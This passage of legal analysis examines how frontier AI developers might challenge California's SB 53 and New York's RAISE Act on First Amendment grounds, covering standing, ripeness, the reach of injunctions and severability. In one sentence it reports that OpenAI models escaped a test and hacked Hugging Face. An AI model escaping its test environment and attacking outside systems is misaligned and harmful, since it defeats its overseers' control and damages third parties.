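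Judges are unlikely to decide a case by counting this way. Because Moody leaves room to give some applications more weight than others, a court could reasonably treat the framework as more important than the contact details in a model report, however many of each there are. In the cases where challengers won on reporting duties, the judges did little counting because they found one reason that applied to every company. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows what is at stake when lawyers argue over the scope of a claim. A developer should define what it challenges as narrowly as its best argument allows, and the state should look for the lawful part within it.

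### Does a small class help the challenger?

The small number of covered developers makes a facial challenge easier in some ways. Smith faulted NetChoice for failing to build a record that would let the trial judge consider "every conceivable application" of the Design Code's coverage definition. Nobody could do that for every website that children use, but it is manageable for eight companies. The challenger could give the judge each company's published framework and recent model reports, and show how these documents have changed since the law took effect. It would still lack its rivals' internal assessments, but a claim about the published documents may not need them.

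The companies are also alike in that they all train frontier models, address the same ten topics and use the same statutory definition of catastrophe. The complaint about the Design Code, that a fitness app and a video site have little in common, therefore has much less force here. If the framework compels a disputed opinion from OpenAI, it probably compels one from Google too.

But with so few companies covered, even one company's support for the law matters. Anthropic supports SB 53 and would presumably decline to sign a declaration calling it unduly burdensome. If a court decided that a developer willing to publish suffers no First Amendment injury, the framework duty would have at least one valid application in five. The challenge would then fail under the Salerno rule, though four invalid applications out of five would still be enough under the overbreadth test. The charity donor case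 gives the challenger a good answer, because the Court held there that the rule was invalid even though some donors were willing to be named. That answer works only if the defect is in the state's justification. Under Zauderer, the burden on each company counts, so a developer's willingness to publish is evidence for the state.

The better argument against a facial suit is that large frontier developers don't need one. The overbreadth test exists to protect people who are unlikely to sue for themselves, but these developers all have revenue above $500 million and can hire lawyers. A single maximum penalty in California is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest of them, although penalties for several violations could add up. In Moody, Justice Alito doubted that the relaxed overbreadth test should apply when the plaintiff represents nearly everyone the law regulates. If all the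 covered companies sued together, an as-applied order for each of them would give almost the same relief as a facial ruling.

It would leave out future entrants. A company that crosses the thresholds in 2028 would have to bring its own case, though it could cite the earlier one. The smaller frontier developers are the most likely to stay quiet out of caution, which is the traditional reason for allowing overbreadth challenges. But the state cannot collect these civil penalties from them, and they have none of the duties most open to challenge.

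The small number of covered developers makes a facial challenge easier to prove but weakens the challenger's reason for bringing one. That weakness seems unlikely to defeat a challenge to a single uniform duty. X Corp. could have challenged AB 587 only as applied to itself, and the Ninth Circuit still gave it a facial ruling. But if a claim depends on one developer's secrets or internal tests, a judge will have good reason to ask why the developer did not bring an as-applied challenge.

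### Singling out a few speakers

Laws that burden only a few speakers face an older objection. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that publications used. The state exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink each year, so most newspapers paid nothing. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed the tax, and the Minneapolis Star's owner paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court objected both that the state had singled out the press and that it had targeted a small group within the press. A government that can aim a burden at a few large publishers can use it to punish or threaten them.

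The close parallel between SB 53 and Minnesota's tax may trouble the law's defenders. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a State Assembly committee analysis described a light-touch bill aimed at the developers of the most powerful and expensive models. Minnesota also said it was sparing small businesses. New York goes further and bills large developers, in proportional shares, for the cost of administering its law. The charge falls on a handful of companies, some of which could claim to be speakers. Unlike Minnesota's tax, though, it pays for regulating those companies, and the Court has allowed such fees since Cox v. New Hampshire (1941), a case about parade permits.

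The states' best reply comes from TikTok v. Garland (2025). Congress had passed a law that named TikTok and would effectively ban it in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. TikTok argued that singling it out required strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court disagreed because a speaker's special characteristics can justify treating it differently. It found that justification in TikTok's size, its exposure to control by a foreign adversary and the amount of personal data it collects. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

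A law that applies to anyone above a computing threshold targets particular companies much less directly than one that names them. The computing threshold also has a plausible connection to danger. Epoch AI describes training compute as a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, and more capable models can presumably do more harm. The revenue threshold is harder to justify, because a model is no safer when its developer earns less. The legislature itself found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. California would have to argue that richer companies can more easily handle the paperwork. That is a sensible policy reason, but Minnesota made roughly the same argument.

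TikTok has limits as a precedent. The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law targeting any other speaker would need its own analysis. The case concerned a rule about who may own a platform, not an order to publish anything, and it involved national security, where judges defer to Congress.

A developer would like the singling-out argument because it would apply to every covered company at once. If the thresholds themselves were the defect, the developer could claim that all 30 applications in the invented law were invalid, including those that look harmless. NetChoice's similar theory about the Design Code's coverage definition failed in March 2026. Under Smith's opinion in that case, a court must also first ask whether a law restricts expressive conduct or inevitably singles out "those engaged in expressive activity". A computing threshold does not obviously single them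 out, since it would apply equally to a company that trained a model and never released it. The argument is therefore more likely to justify stricter review of the framework and the risk summaries, where the law already compels speech, than to invalidate the whistleblower rules along with them.

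## Suing before a frontier AI law is enforced

No developer, trade group or federal agency appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. By then, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and New York was about to start enforcing the RAISE Act. The likely plaintiffs were challenging other laws. xAI had sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over different AI laws, and NetChoice was challenging a California law that will soon require social media platforms to display mental health warnings, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

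### Who might sue

Few of the covered companies seem eager to sue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI opposed it, but then its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company asked for a tougher law in August. The request did not waive OpenAI's constitutional rights, but the state's lawyers would quote it if the company sued. xAI is the most likely plaintiff, but in its motion against AB 2013 it cited a frontier AI framework that it had published on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

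The federal government could sue too. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned in January that the RAISE Act could face a challenge from the Justice Department, which had a new task force for such cases. In April the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act. Colorado's law was the only state AI law that President Trump's 2025 executive order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

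The Justice Department's argument in Colorado would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because those laws do not regulate discrimination. The department claimed that Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination themselves compel discrimination by race and sex, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). The federal government also has no free speech right of its own to assert, so it would more likely argue that the frontier laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with federal law. The conflict argument would be easier if Congress passed a law displacing state AI rules, but the main proposal was still a discussion draft in November, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

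### A credible threat of enforcement

A company that sues before the state acts must show a credible threat of enforcement. The leading case is Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014). During the 2010 election, an anti-abortion group accused an Ohio congressman, Steven Driehaus, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission under a law against false campaign statements, and a panel found probable cause. He lost the election and dropped the complaint, but the group wanted to make similar accusations against other politicians.

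The Supreme Court unanimously let the group's suit go ahead. To sue before a law is enforced, a plaintiff must intend to do something the Constitution arguably protects, the law must arguably forbid it, and the threat of enforcement must be credible. The threat was credible because the commission had already acted against the group once, it handled such complaints regularly, and anyone could file one. The group did not have to admit that its accusations were false in order to sue. By the same reasoning, a developer should not have to admit that its framework violates SB 53.

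A developer challenging a disclosure law has to say what information it would withhold, because the conduct it intends is silence. NetChoice did not do this in the Design Code case, where Judge Freeman noted that it had not identified any member that planned to break the law.

There is evidence that California and New York intend to enforce these laws. In late September 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in an investigation that includes the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office is also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. In November, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Neither step is a penalty action, but New York would have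 difficulty arguing that it has no plans to enforce the Act when it has just created a unit to do so.

Smaller frontier developers would have more trouble establishing standing, because the civil penalties do not apply to them. A small developer might not have standing unless the state threatened to use some other statute against it.

### Rules that do not exist yet

A claim must also be ripe, meaning it does not depend on events that may never happen. Judges ask whether they can decide the issue now and how much waiting would harm the plaintiff.

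Part of the Feeds case failed this test. SB 976 requires companies to determine whether users are minors, under regulations that the Attorney General had until 2027 to adopt. The trial judge held NetChoice's November 2024 challenge to that requirement premature because the regulations did not yet exist, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed. A rule that lets a company estimate age from data it already holds would burden adults much less than one that makes everybody upload a passport, and nobody knew which kind of rule California would choose.

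Most of SB 53 does not have this problem. The statute itself lists the topics a framework must cover and has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. A claim that those topics force every developer to discuss a contested subject will not become riper with time.

A claim about how much detail the state wants, by contrast, may be premature before enforcement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the required level of detail, and even which companies the policy should cover, among the choices that will shape SB 53 for years. A developer that fears having to reveal a particular test may be told that California has never asked for it. In New York, a company would also have to wait before challenging any reporting requirement that the state's new AI office might add by regulation.

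Because Colorado had not finished its rulemaking, xAI agreed to wait until the rules were complete to file its injunction motion. In return, the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on that motion (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The agreement gave xAI most of what an injunction would have given it, but did not protect other developers.

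### Harm to a company that already publishes

To get a preliminary injunction, a company must also show that it will probably suffer irreparable harm before the case ends. A developer would argue, as xAI did in its motion against AB 2013, that even a brief loss of First Amendment rights is irreparable, that a disclosed secret cannot become secret again, and that a company cannot recover its compliance costs from the state. The Ninth Circuit has called irreparable harm "relatively easy to establish" in speech cases.

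Suing before enforcement is harder for a developer that has already published a safety framework. An injunction cannot undo that publication, so the developer has to point to a future requirement, such as the next yearly review, model report or confidential filing. It also has to explain what it would do differently if it won. If a company voluntarily published a 30-page framework in 2024 and then a 34-page one under SB 53, with the extra four pages on topics that the statute added, its injury is mostly having to publish those four pages.

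The company could answer that it has lost the freedom to stop publishing, or to publish something shorter. That is a First Amendment injury, since choosing to speak this year does not oblige a company to speak next year. But a judge who asks whether the company has any plan to stop will want more than a statement that it might.

xAI tried to get around a similar difficulty. It told Judge Bernal that it had posted a limited summary of its training data "as a precaution," and that its harm would come if California found the summary insufficient and demanded more. This is a sensible way to describe the injury, but it makes the harm depend on a decision the state has not made, which brings back the ripeness problem. A company that has published nothing would have a much clearer injury. It would also be risking a penalty of up to $1 million.

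Delay makes these problems worse, as it did for xAI in Minnesota. A developer that sued over SB 53 now would have to explain why it had complied for eleven months, and one that waited until the last week of December to seek emergency relief against the RAISE Act would repeat xAI's mistake. In the Feeds case, by contrast, NetChoice sued and moved for an injunction on the same day, less than eight weeks after the governor signed SB 976, according to the Northern District of California (2024). A new event, such as a letter demanding more detail, would give a late plaintiff a better reason for the delay.

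### What a trade group may claim for its members

A trade group could sue in place of the developers. NetChoice's members include Google and Meta, both of which probably have to comply with SB 53. Under Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission (1977), a group may sue for its members if at least one member could sue in its own right, the case relates to the group's purpose, and neither the claim nor the relief requires individual members to take part.

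The last condition defeated NetChoice's as-applied claims in the Feeds case, which it brought for five of its members in addition to its facial claims. In its *Plaintiff’s Supplemental Brief Regarding Associational Standing* (2024), NetChoice stressed that it sought a declaration and an injunction, which trade groups often win without proof from each member. Judge Davila thought the nature of the claims mattered more than the relief. The Ninth Circuit agreed, because the claims depended on how each member's feed worked. NetChoice challenged that holding in its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025).

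Oddly, NetChoice could bring only the harder of its two claims. The facial claim required evidence about every covered company in the country, and it failed for lack of evidence. The as-applied claim, which NetChoice could not bring, required evidence about only five companies. The reasoning is that a facial claim concerns the statute's whole range of uses, which a group can try to document with experts and declarations, while an as-applied claim concerns what one company does, which that company knows best.

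A uniform reporting duty should be a smaller obstacle to a trade association suing on its members' behalf. The best support is *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, where the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice was likely to win its challenge to the default setting that hides likes, and described the setting as unconstitutional "as applied to its members." The court did not ask the members to join the suit. Every member had to hide the same information, so the court did not need to study any member's algorithm.

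Whether a group could do the same with SB 53 depends on its argument. If it objects that the statute makes every developer organize a public document around the state's idea of catastrophic risk, the court can decide from the statute's text. If it objects that the work is too burdensome, the court will want to know how many people each member employs on it and what each member published before. If it objects that the law exposes trade secrets, the members will have to describe them, and the group will face the same problem it did with the feeds.

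NetChoice's new suit over mental health warnings is an easier case for an association than a challenge to SB 53 would be. A required warning is much the same on every platform, but under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework. A judge who reads two frameworks may decide that the duty affects the two companies differently.

### How far an injunction reaches

Until recently, a federal judge who thought a law invalid on its face could forbid the government to enforce it against anyone. In Trump v. CASA (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions. The case concerned President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, which several judges had blocked nationwide. Justice Barrett wrote that a judge may give complete relief to the plaintiffs and no more. She based this on the powers Congress gave the federal courts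 in 1789, so the rule presumably applies to injunctions against state laws too.

CASA makes facial challenges less attractive. A developer that proves SB 53's framework duty invalid for everyone may now receive an order that protects only itself, the same relief it would have received in an as-applied challenge, which requires proving much less. The facial standard is no easier to meet. About ten weeks after CASA, Judge Nelson still demanded a full account of SB 976's applications in the Feeds case. To win the "statewide relief" it requests from AB 2013, xAI now has to overcome CASA as well as meet the facial standard.

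CASA still allows class actions, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Frontier developers probably can't use them, because a class must be too large for all its members to practically join one case, and there are only five to eight of these companies.

Large developers also don't need a class action. Suppose SB 53 covers eight of them, and five sue and win orders limited to themselves. California could then enforce the framework duty against only three companies. If those three publish their frameworks willingly, the state could no longer compel any developer that objects. Five similar victories would barely affect SB 253, which covers nearly 2,000 companies. The developers could also keep their evidence separate by filing their own suits, as Meta, TikTok and YouTube did in the cases Judge Davila decided in a single order.

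State borders are a bigger limit, because an order against California's Attorney General does not bind New York's. Illinois also has a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws require developers to publish much the same information, and a document posted online for New York can also be read in California. After January 1, 2027, a developer that wins only in California will still have to publish a framework. California could reasonably question what the injunction would accomplish, though the developer would avoid that state's penalties.

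A Justice Department suit could lead to a broader injunction than any developer's suit. If a judge agreed that SB 53 conflicted with federal law, complete relief for the United States might mean blocking enforcement against everyone.

A plaintiff that loses can sometimes still halt a law for months while it appeals. On December 31, 2024, Judge Davila refused to block most of SB 976. Two days later he agreed to pause the entire law while NetChoice appealed, and on January 28 the Ninth Circuit issued its own pause for the rest of the appeal, according to NetChoice's timeline of the case. The court did not rule until September. By contrast, AB 2013 has stayed in force throughout xAI's appeal.

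### Three courses on the same facts

Suppose that in March 2027 California's Attorney General writes to a large developer, objecting that its framework is too vague about how it decides that a model is dangerous and demanding a fuller account within 60 days. The developer thinks complying would commit it to a view on a disputed question and reveal an unusual testing method. It could ask its trade association to bring a facial suit, bring an as-applied suit itself, or refuse and defend itself if the state seeks a penalty.

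| | Facial suit by an association | As-applied suit by the developer | Defense in a penalty action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must prove | One member has standing; the duty is invalid in enough of its applications; irreparable harm | A credible threat to itself; the duty is invalid on its own facts; irreparable harm | That the law is invalid on its face or as applied, if the state first proves a violation |
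| Main risk | Losing for lack of evidence about other companies | Revealing its methods to the state's lawyers | Civil penalties, and a state court instead of a federal one |
| Order protects | The association's members | The developer | The developer |

The association would use the letter only to show that one member has standing. Its main argument would have to be that the duty is unconstitutional for every developer, so the company's unusual testing method would be of little help. Members that support the law might object to the suit, and California would certainly quote them. But the association offers political cover to a company that has just had a safety incident and may not want its name on a case against a safety law.

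The developer's own suit fits these facts best. The letter shows a credible threat of enforcement, makes the dispute ripe and identifies the additional disclosure as the harm. The developer doesn't need evidence about its rivals, but it must tell the judge about its testing method. The state will reply that SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets, so the argument that the law forces the developer to take a position is more promising than the argument about secrecy. If the Ninth Circuit accepted it, other developers could cite the opinion.

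Refusing and waiting costs the least if the state never sues, but it is the riskiest course if the state does. The developer would not have to prove standing or irreparable harm. It could win without a constitutional ruling by persuading the court that its framework was already detailed enough, and it could still argue overbreadth, as Hansen did in his criminal case. But the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and a judge may not be lenient with a company that ignored a written warning. The case would probably stay in the California courts, because federal judges usually refuse to interfere once a state has begun this kind of enforcement action, under a rule from Younger v. Harris (1971).

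A real dispute of this kind may be developing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for the danger of losing control of a model. If California sought a penalty, OpenAI could dispute the facts or raise the First Amendment. The constitutional defense would be difficult because the state would say it was only holding the company to its own promise. Judge Freeman blocked a rule that let California enforce companies' published content policies, but a promise to publish a risk assessment involves much less editorial judgment than a ban on hateful posts.

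If the developer sues before the letter arrives, California can argue that the dispute is premature, but if it waits until the state has filed for penalties, it will probably lose access to federal court. The two charities in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta sued between those two points, after California had threatened them with fines.

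## Severability: what survives if one duty is struck down

If a developer defeats one duty in SB 53, severability determines whether the rest of the law stays in force. It offers a challenger a way around *Moody*. If the other provisions cannot stand without the invalid one, the court blocks them too, and nobody has to show that they violate the First Amendment in even one application. NetChoice has twice argued that the rest of the Design Code must fall with its invalid provisions. Judge Freeman agreed both times, and the Ninth Circuit undid most of the result each time.

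### California's test

State law governs severability even in federal court, because the judge is trying to work out what the state legislature would have wanted. Courts in two states could therefore treat nearly identical AI laws differently.

In California, the invalid part of a law must be separable from the rest in three ways. It is grammatically separable if a court can remove it without affecting the wording of the other provisions. It is functionally separable if the other provisions can operate and be enforced without it. It is volitionally separable if the legislature would have adopted the rest had it foreseen the invalidation.

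Suppose the invented law that makes businesses post their street address and opening hours also gives them ten days to correct "the posted address" after a move. If a court strikes down the address duty, the correction rule falls too, because it refers to a posting the law no longer requires. The opening-hours duty passes the grammatical and functional tests, since a shop can post its hours without its address. It passes the volitional test only if legislators wanted the hours posted for their own sake.

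The leading case on legislative intent is the California Supreme Court's *Cal. Redevelopment Assoc. v. Matosantos* (2011). The legislature had passed one bill dissolving local redevelopment agencies and another letting them continue if their communities made certain payments. The court struck down the second bill and kept the first. It asked whether a legislature that knew only part of its work would be valid "would have preferred that part to nothing," rather than whether legislators would have preferred to have both bills, as they obviously would have.

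A severability clause, in which the legislature declares that the rest of a law should survive if part of it is struck down, creates a presumption in favor of severing. The Design Code has no such clause, so the judges had to infer the legislature's intent from the bill's text and history.

### The Design Code, 2023 to 2026

Freeman's September 2023 injunction covered the entire Act, partly because of the 90-day period for fixing violations (the cure period). Only businesses that had substantially complied with the report duty could use this period, so it could not operate without that duty. Freeman regarded the cure period as a condition the state had to satisfy before it could enforce the rest of the Act.

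In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (August 2024), the Ninth Circuit kept the report duty blocked as compelled speech. The only other provisions it kept blocked were those that explicitly refer to the report, including the cure period and the duties to give the Attorney General a list of completed reports and copies of them. The panel reasoned that these provisions no longer made grammatical sense without the report duty.

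The panel rejected Freeman's view that none of the other provisions could function. A working group on children's data could still make recommendations to the legislature, and a business could still signal to children when someone was tracking them, even if it had never written a report. The panel did not decide whether legislators would have wanted the state to enforce such rules without a cure period.

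NetChoice's victory had thus removed a protection for its own members. If the remaining provisions took effect, a business could face the Act's per-child penalties with no guaranteed chance to correct its mistake. Back in the trial court, NetChoice argued for the first time that the legislature would never have passed the law without that protection.

NetChoice's best evidence was the bill's history, which Freeman set out in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The bill went through five versions in 2022. The June 30 version had no cure period, and the Senate Appropriations Committee sent it to the suspense file, where the committee holds bills while it considers their cost. The August 11 version added a 45-day cure period. The Senate lengthened it to 90 days on August 22, and the bill then passed. Assemblymember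 Buffy Wicks, a co-author, highlighted the provision when she presented the final version for a vote. NetChoice also pointed out that the legislature had told regulators to look to Britain for guidance, and that British guidance emphasizes compliance over fines.

Freeman found that the remaining duties could function without the report, but she accepted NetChoice's account of the legislature's intent. Legislators had seen several versions without the 90-day period and passed none of them. She could not "say with confidence" that they would have adopted the rest of the Act without that period, so she blocked the whole Act on this ground as well as on NetChoice's theory about the coverage definition.

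In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated that ruling too. Its opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* gives several reasons for doubting NetChoice's account:

- The August amendments also changed the age estimation and dark patterns provisions and exempted broadband and telecommunications services, so any of those changes might have helped the bill pass.
- The Act penalizes only negligent and intentional violations, so removing the cure period would not obviously create the "punitive, strict liability regime" that NetChoice described.
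- A committee report said that other child privacy laws let platforms treat everyone as an adult unless they actually know otherwise, a gap that legislators may have wanted to close with or without a cure period.

The panel said it could not tell from the existing record whether the rest of the Act is severable, and it sent the question back to Freeman.

The panel's position is more persuasive. A committee's decision to hold a bill while it considers the cost is weak evidence of why the full legislature later passed it. NetChoice's strongest fact is the change in the cure period from 45 days to 90, because Freeman found no other significant amendment in that last revision. But legislators who prefer 90 days to 45 may still prefer a law with no cure period to no law, which is the comparison *Matosantos* requires. Wicks's floor statement is better evidence because her colleagues heard it before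 they voted, but it shows only that the provision was a selling point. California's evidence is no stronger, because almost every statute has a statement of purpose, and a general wish to protect children does not show what legislators would have given up to pass the bill.

With evidence this thin, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Freeman wanted to be confident that the legislature would have passed the remainder, so doubt helped NetChoice. Doubt helped the state in the Ninth Circuit, which faulted NetChoice for failing to establish that the cure period was essential. A developer seeking to enjoin all of SB 53 should expect to carry that burden, and the law's severability clause would make it heavier.

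### How X Corp. v. Bonta ended

The 2024 ruling on AB 587 raised the same issue, and no court resolved it. After finding three parts of the social media report probably unconstitutional, the Ninth Circuit noted that neither side had briefed severability on appeal. The state's lawyer had suggested at oral argument that the trial judge should handle it. The panel told the judge to decide whether those parts could be severed and, if so, whether to block any of the other provisions X Corp. had challenged.

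The parties settled first. California conceded that the three parts violate the First Amendment "facially and as applied to Plaintiff" (Goldman 2025, *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*). The state agreed to pay X Corp. $345,576 toward the cost of the case, and X Corp. dropped its challenge to the rest of the law. The federal court in Sacramento entered final judgment in March 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

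The settlement left the rest of AB 587 in force, as a ruling in favor of severability would have. Large platforms must still post their terms of service and file the remaining parts of the report, including a detailed description of how they moderate content. Goldman believes the duty to describe moderation is also unconstitutional. He expects companies to satisfy it with generalities and doubts the state will want to enforce it, because doing so would invite as-applied challenges.

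A frontier developer might accept a similar bargain. If the state gave up the one disclosure that troubled the developer, it would have little reason to pay to litigate the rest. Its competitors would then still be bound by the remaining duties, without any ruling on whether those duties are valid.

### Severing an application

In all of these rulings, the judges decided which parts of a statute's text to keep. A court can also leave the text intact and bar the state from enforcing it in certain situations.

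The standard example is *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood of Northern New England* (2006). New Hampshire required doctors to notify a parent 48 hours before performing an abortion on a minor, with no exception for emergencies that threatened her health. The lower courts blocked the whole law. The Supreme Court unanimously told them to reconsider, because only a small fraction of the law's applications raised this problem. If the legislators would have preferred a law with an emergency exception to no law, a judge could block enforcement in emergencies and leave the notice rule in place otherwise.

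An as-applied ruling can block a law's enforcement against a particular plaintiff without striking any of its text. If SB 53's framework duty would force one developer to reveal a secret method, but its other applications are valid, the judge can bar California from demanding that information from that developer and leave the whole statute in force. Such a victory gives the developer a weak basis for attacking the rest of the law, because the legislature would have lost only one application of the framework duty, which would still bind the developer's competitors.

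Courts will not always sever applications, even when a legislature has asked them to. In Reno v. ACLU, the federal ban on indecent online messages had a clause meant to preserve its valid applications. The Supreme Court deleted the words "or indecent" from one provision, which left a ban on obscene messages. It refused to preserve the rest for whatever applications might be constitutional, because the statute gave no guidance on where to draw the line. Freeman had the same difficulty drawing a line in NetChoice's partial challenge to the Design Code's limits on data use.

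California courts also refuse to sever when the result would be a different law from the one the legislature wanted. *Severability of a Statute in California*, a guide by the law firm Simas & Associates, discusses Metromedia v. San Diego, which concerned a city ban on billboards. After the U.S. Supreme Court objected to the ban's effect on noncommercial messages, the California Supreme Court declined in 1982 to limit the ban to commercial messages because the narrower ordinance would have achieved the city's goals less effectively.

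Under SB 53's severability clause, if any provision "or its application" is invalid, the other provisions and applications survive if they can take effect without it. That should help California argue for narrow relief. If a court thought the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could not constitutionally apply to political debate, for example, it could protect that speech and keep the rest of the ban, with some assurance that legislators would have approved. But the clause cannot defeat every facial challenge. If it could, a legislature could write any speech restriction as broadly as it liked and leave judges to narrow it.

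### If SB 53's risk summaries fall

Suppose first that a court strikes down only the requirement that large developers summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the model report. The California Legislature put this requirement in a separate paragraph from the one covering basic facts about the model, so it is easy to remove. A neighboring provision that lets developers publish either set of information inside a longer document would still mention the summaries, but that mention would have no effect, and the provision would still work for the basic facts.

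No other duty depends on the summaries. If a court struck down the duty to publish them, a large developer would still have to publish its framework and carry out any assessments promised there, but it wouldn't have to publish the results. The state wouldn't receive the results automatically either, because the confidential filings cover only risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The Attorney General would have to ask for the results, as he did when he subpoenaed OpenAI.

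The bill's history supports severing. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took assessments of internal use out of the public disclosures. Legislators who accepted those changes would probably also have accepted a law without the risk summaries. A developer could answer that legislators made these concessions to get public reporting, which they would lose if the summaries were struck down. That argument is unlikely to overcome the severability clause.

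### If the framework duty falls

Losing the framework would do much more damage, because several other duties refer to it. The table shows how each of SB 53's duties would fare.

| Duty | If only the risk summaries fall | If the whole framework duty falls |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Stays | Falls, along with its yearly review |
| Basic facts about a model | Stay | Stay |
| Risk summaries | Fall | Have nothing to summarize unless the developer keeps a framework voluntarily |
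| Confidential filings | Stay | Stay, but could be empty |
| Incident reports | Stay | Stay |
| Ban on false statements | Stays | Stays; the part about frameworks covers only voluntary ones |
| Whistleblower rules | Stay | Stay, with fewer violations to report |

The risk summaries depend almost completely on the framework. They must cover assessments conducted "pursuant to" it and other steps taken to fulfill it, so a developer with no framework would have almost nothing to summarize.

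The duty to make confidential filings is less closely tied to the framework. It covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use and does not mention the framework, so it would pass the grammatical test. But the framework is where a developer has to explain how it assesses those risks. Without it, a developer could stop making such assessments and have nothing to file, so the filing duty might accomplish very little.

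If a court struck down only the duty to write a frontier AI framework, a large developer that kept its framework voluntarily could still face a $1 million penalty for breaking it, at least on a literal reading of SB 53. The act defines a framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whether or not the law requires them. Its section on penalties separately lists a large developer's failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework." A court might well decide that the penalty makes no sense without the duty. A careful challenger would still ask for an injunction against both, since otherwise the safest response to winning would be to abandon the framework.

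A court could also strike only the publishing requirement from a large developer's duty to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The other three requirements would still make grammatical sense, and the risk summaries would still have a framework to refer to. But this might not cure the First Amendment defect, because writing the document is compelled speech too, and confidentiality did not save the Design Code's reports. The reasoning of *Metromedia* also weighs against it, since the statute is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and a framework that outsiders cannot read does little for transparency.

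Even if a court struck down the whole framework duty, the duties to disclose basic facts and report incidents, the whistleblower rules and the general ban on false statements would probably survive. The legislature's findings justify several of these duties independently. In them, the legislature called timely incident reporting "essential" and described whistleblower protections as a key instrument of transparency. The Department of Technology could still recommend new definitions, and the state could still plan CalCompute, SB 53's public computing cluster.

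SB 53 preempts (overrides) local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If a court struck down the framework duty but left this provision in place, San Francisco could not adopt its own version of the duty, even though the state would no longer have one. A city could argue that legislators meant to displace local rules only because they were replacing them with a state rule. But most of the statute's other duties would remain, and its severability clause makes no exception for preemption.

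### The RAISE Act under New York law

New York's test comes from *People ex rel. Alpha Portland Cement Co. v. Knapp*, a 1920 tax case. Judge Benjamin Cardozo asked whether the legislature, had it foreseen the partial invalidity, would have wanted the rest of the statute enforced or the whole rejected. He told judges to answer pragmatically, by considering how the law would work "if the knife is laid to the branch instead of at the roots." The test resembles California's volitional test but also includes the functional question.

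The severability clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, covers any invalid "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section or part." Unlike California's, it does not mention applications. A developer could argue that New York's legislators therefore wanted courts to strike text, not exclude particular applications, but that argument seems weak because *Ayotte* treats narrow relief as the normal course unless the legislature would have objected. Still, the omission leaves New York with less statutory text to cite if a court is deciding whether to save a provision for some speakers or situations.

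The risk summaries are a branch in Cardozo's sense, because they again have their own paragraph and the rest of the RAISE Act works without them. The framework is nearer the root, because it supports the risk summaries and part of the ban on false statements, as in California. New York also has no whistleblower rules that would remain if the framework were struck down. The law would still require the basic facts, the confidential filings, the 72-hour incident reports and the ownership statement. That is probably enough for a New York judge to keep it, especially since the legislature separately found incident reporting essential. New York could also still bill large developers for the cost of administering the remaining duties.

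The ownership statement requirement can itself be divided. A court could strike the rule that bars a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current statement, but keep the duty to file, which has its own penalty of $1,000 a day.

New York's act appears to contain a cross-reference error that could matter if a court struck down all of section 1421, the transparency section. Section 1422 requires developers to file summaries of internal-use risk, but the provision that exempts those summaries from public-records requests describes them as filed under section 1421. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error and keep the summaries confidential, but a developer worried about its secrets could ask the judge to settle the point in the order striking down section 1421.

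The New York State Senate authorized the state's AI office to consider a regulation requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If a court blocked only publication, the office could try to require private submission instead. Developers could challenge that regulation as compelled speech. Their best precedent would be the Design Code ruling on confidential reports, though it would not bind a court in New York.
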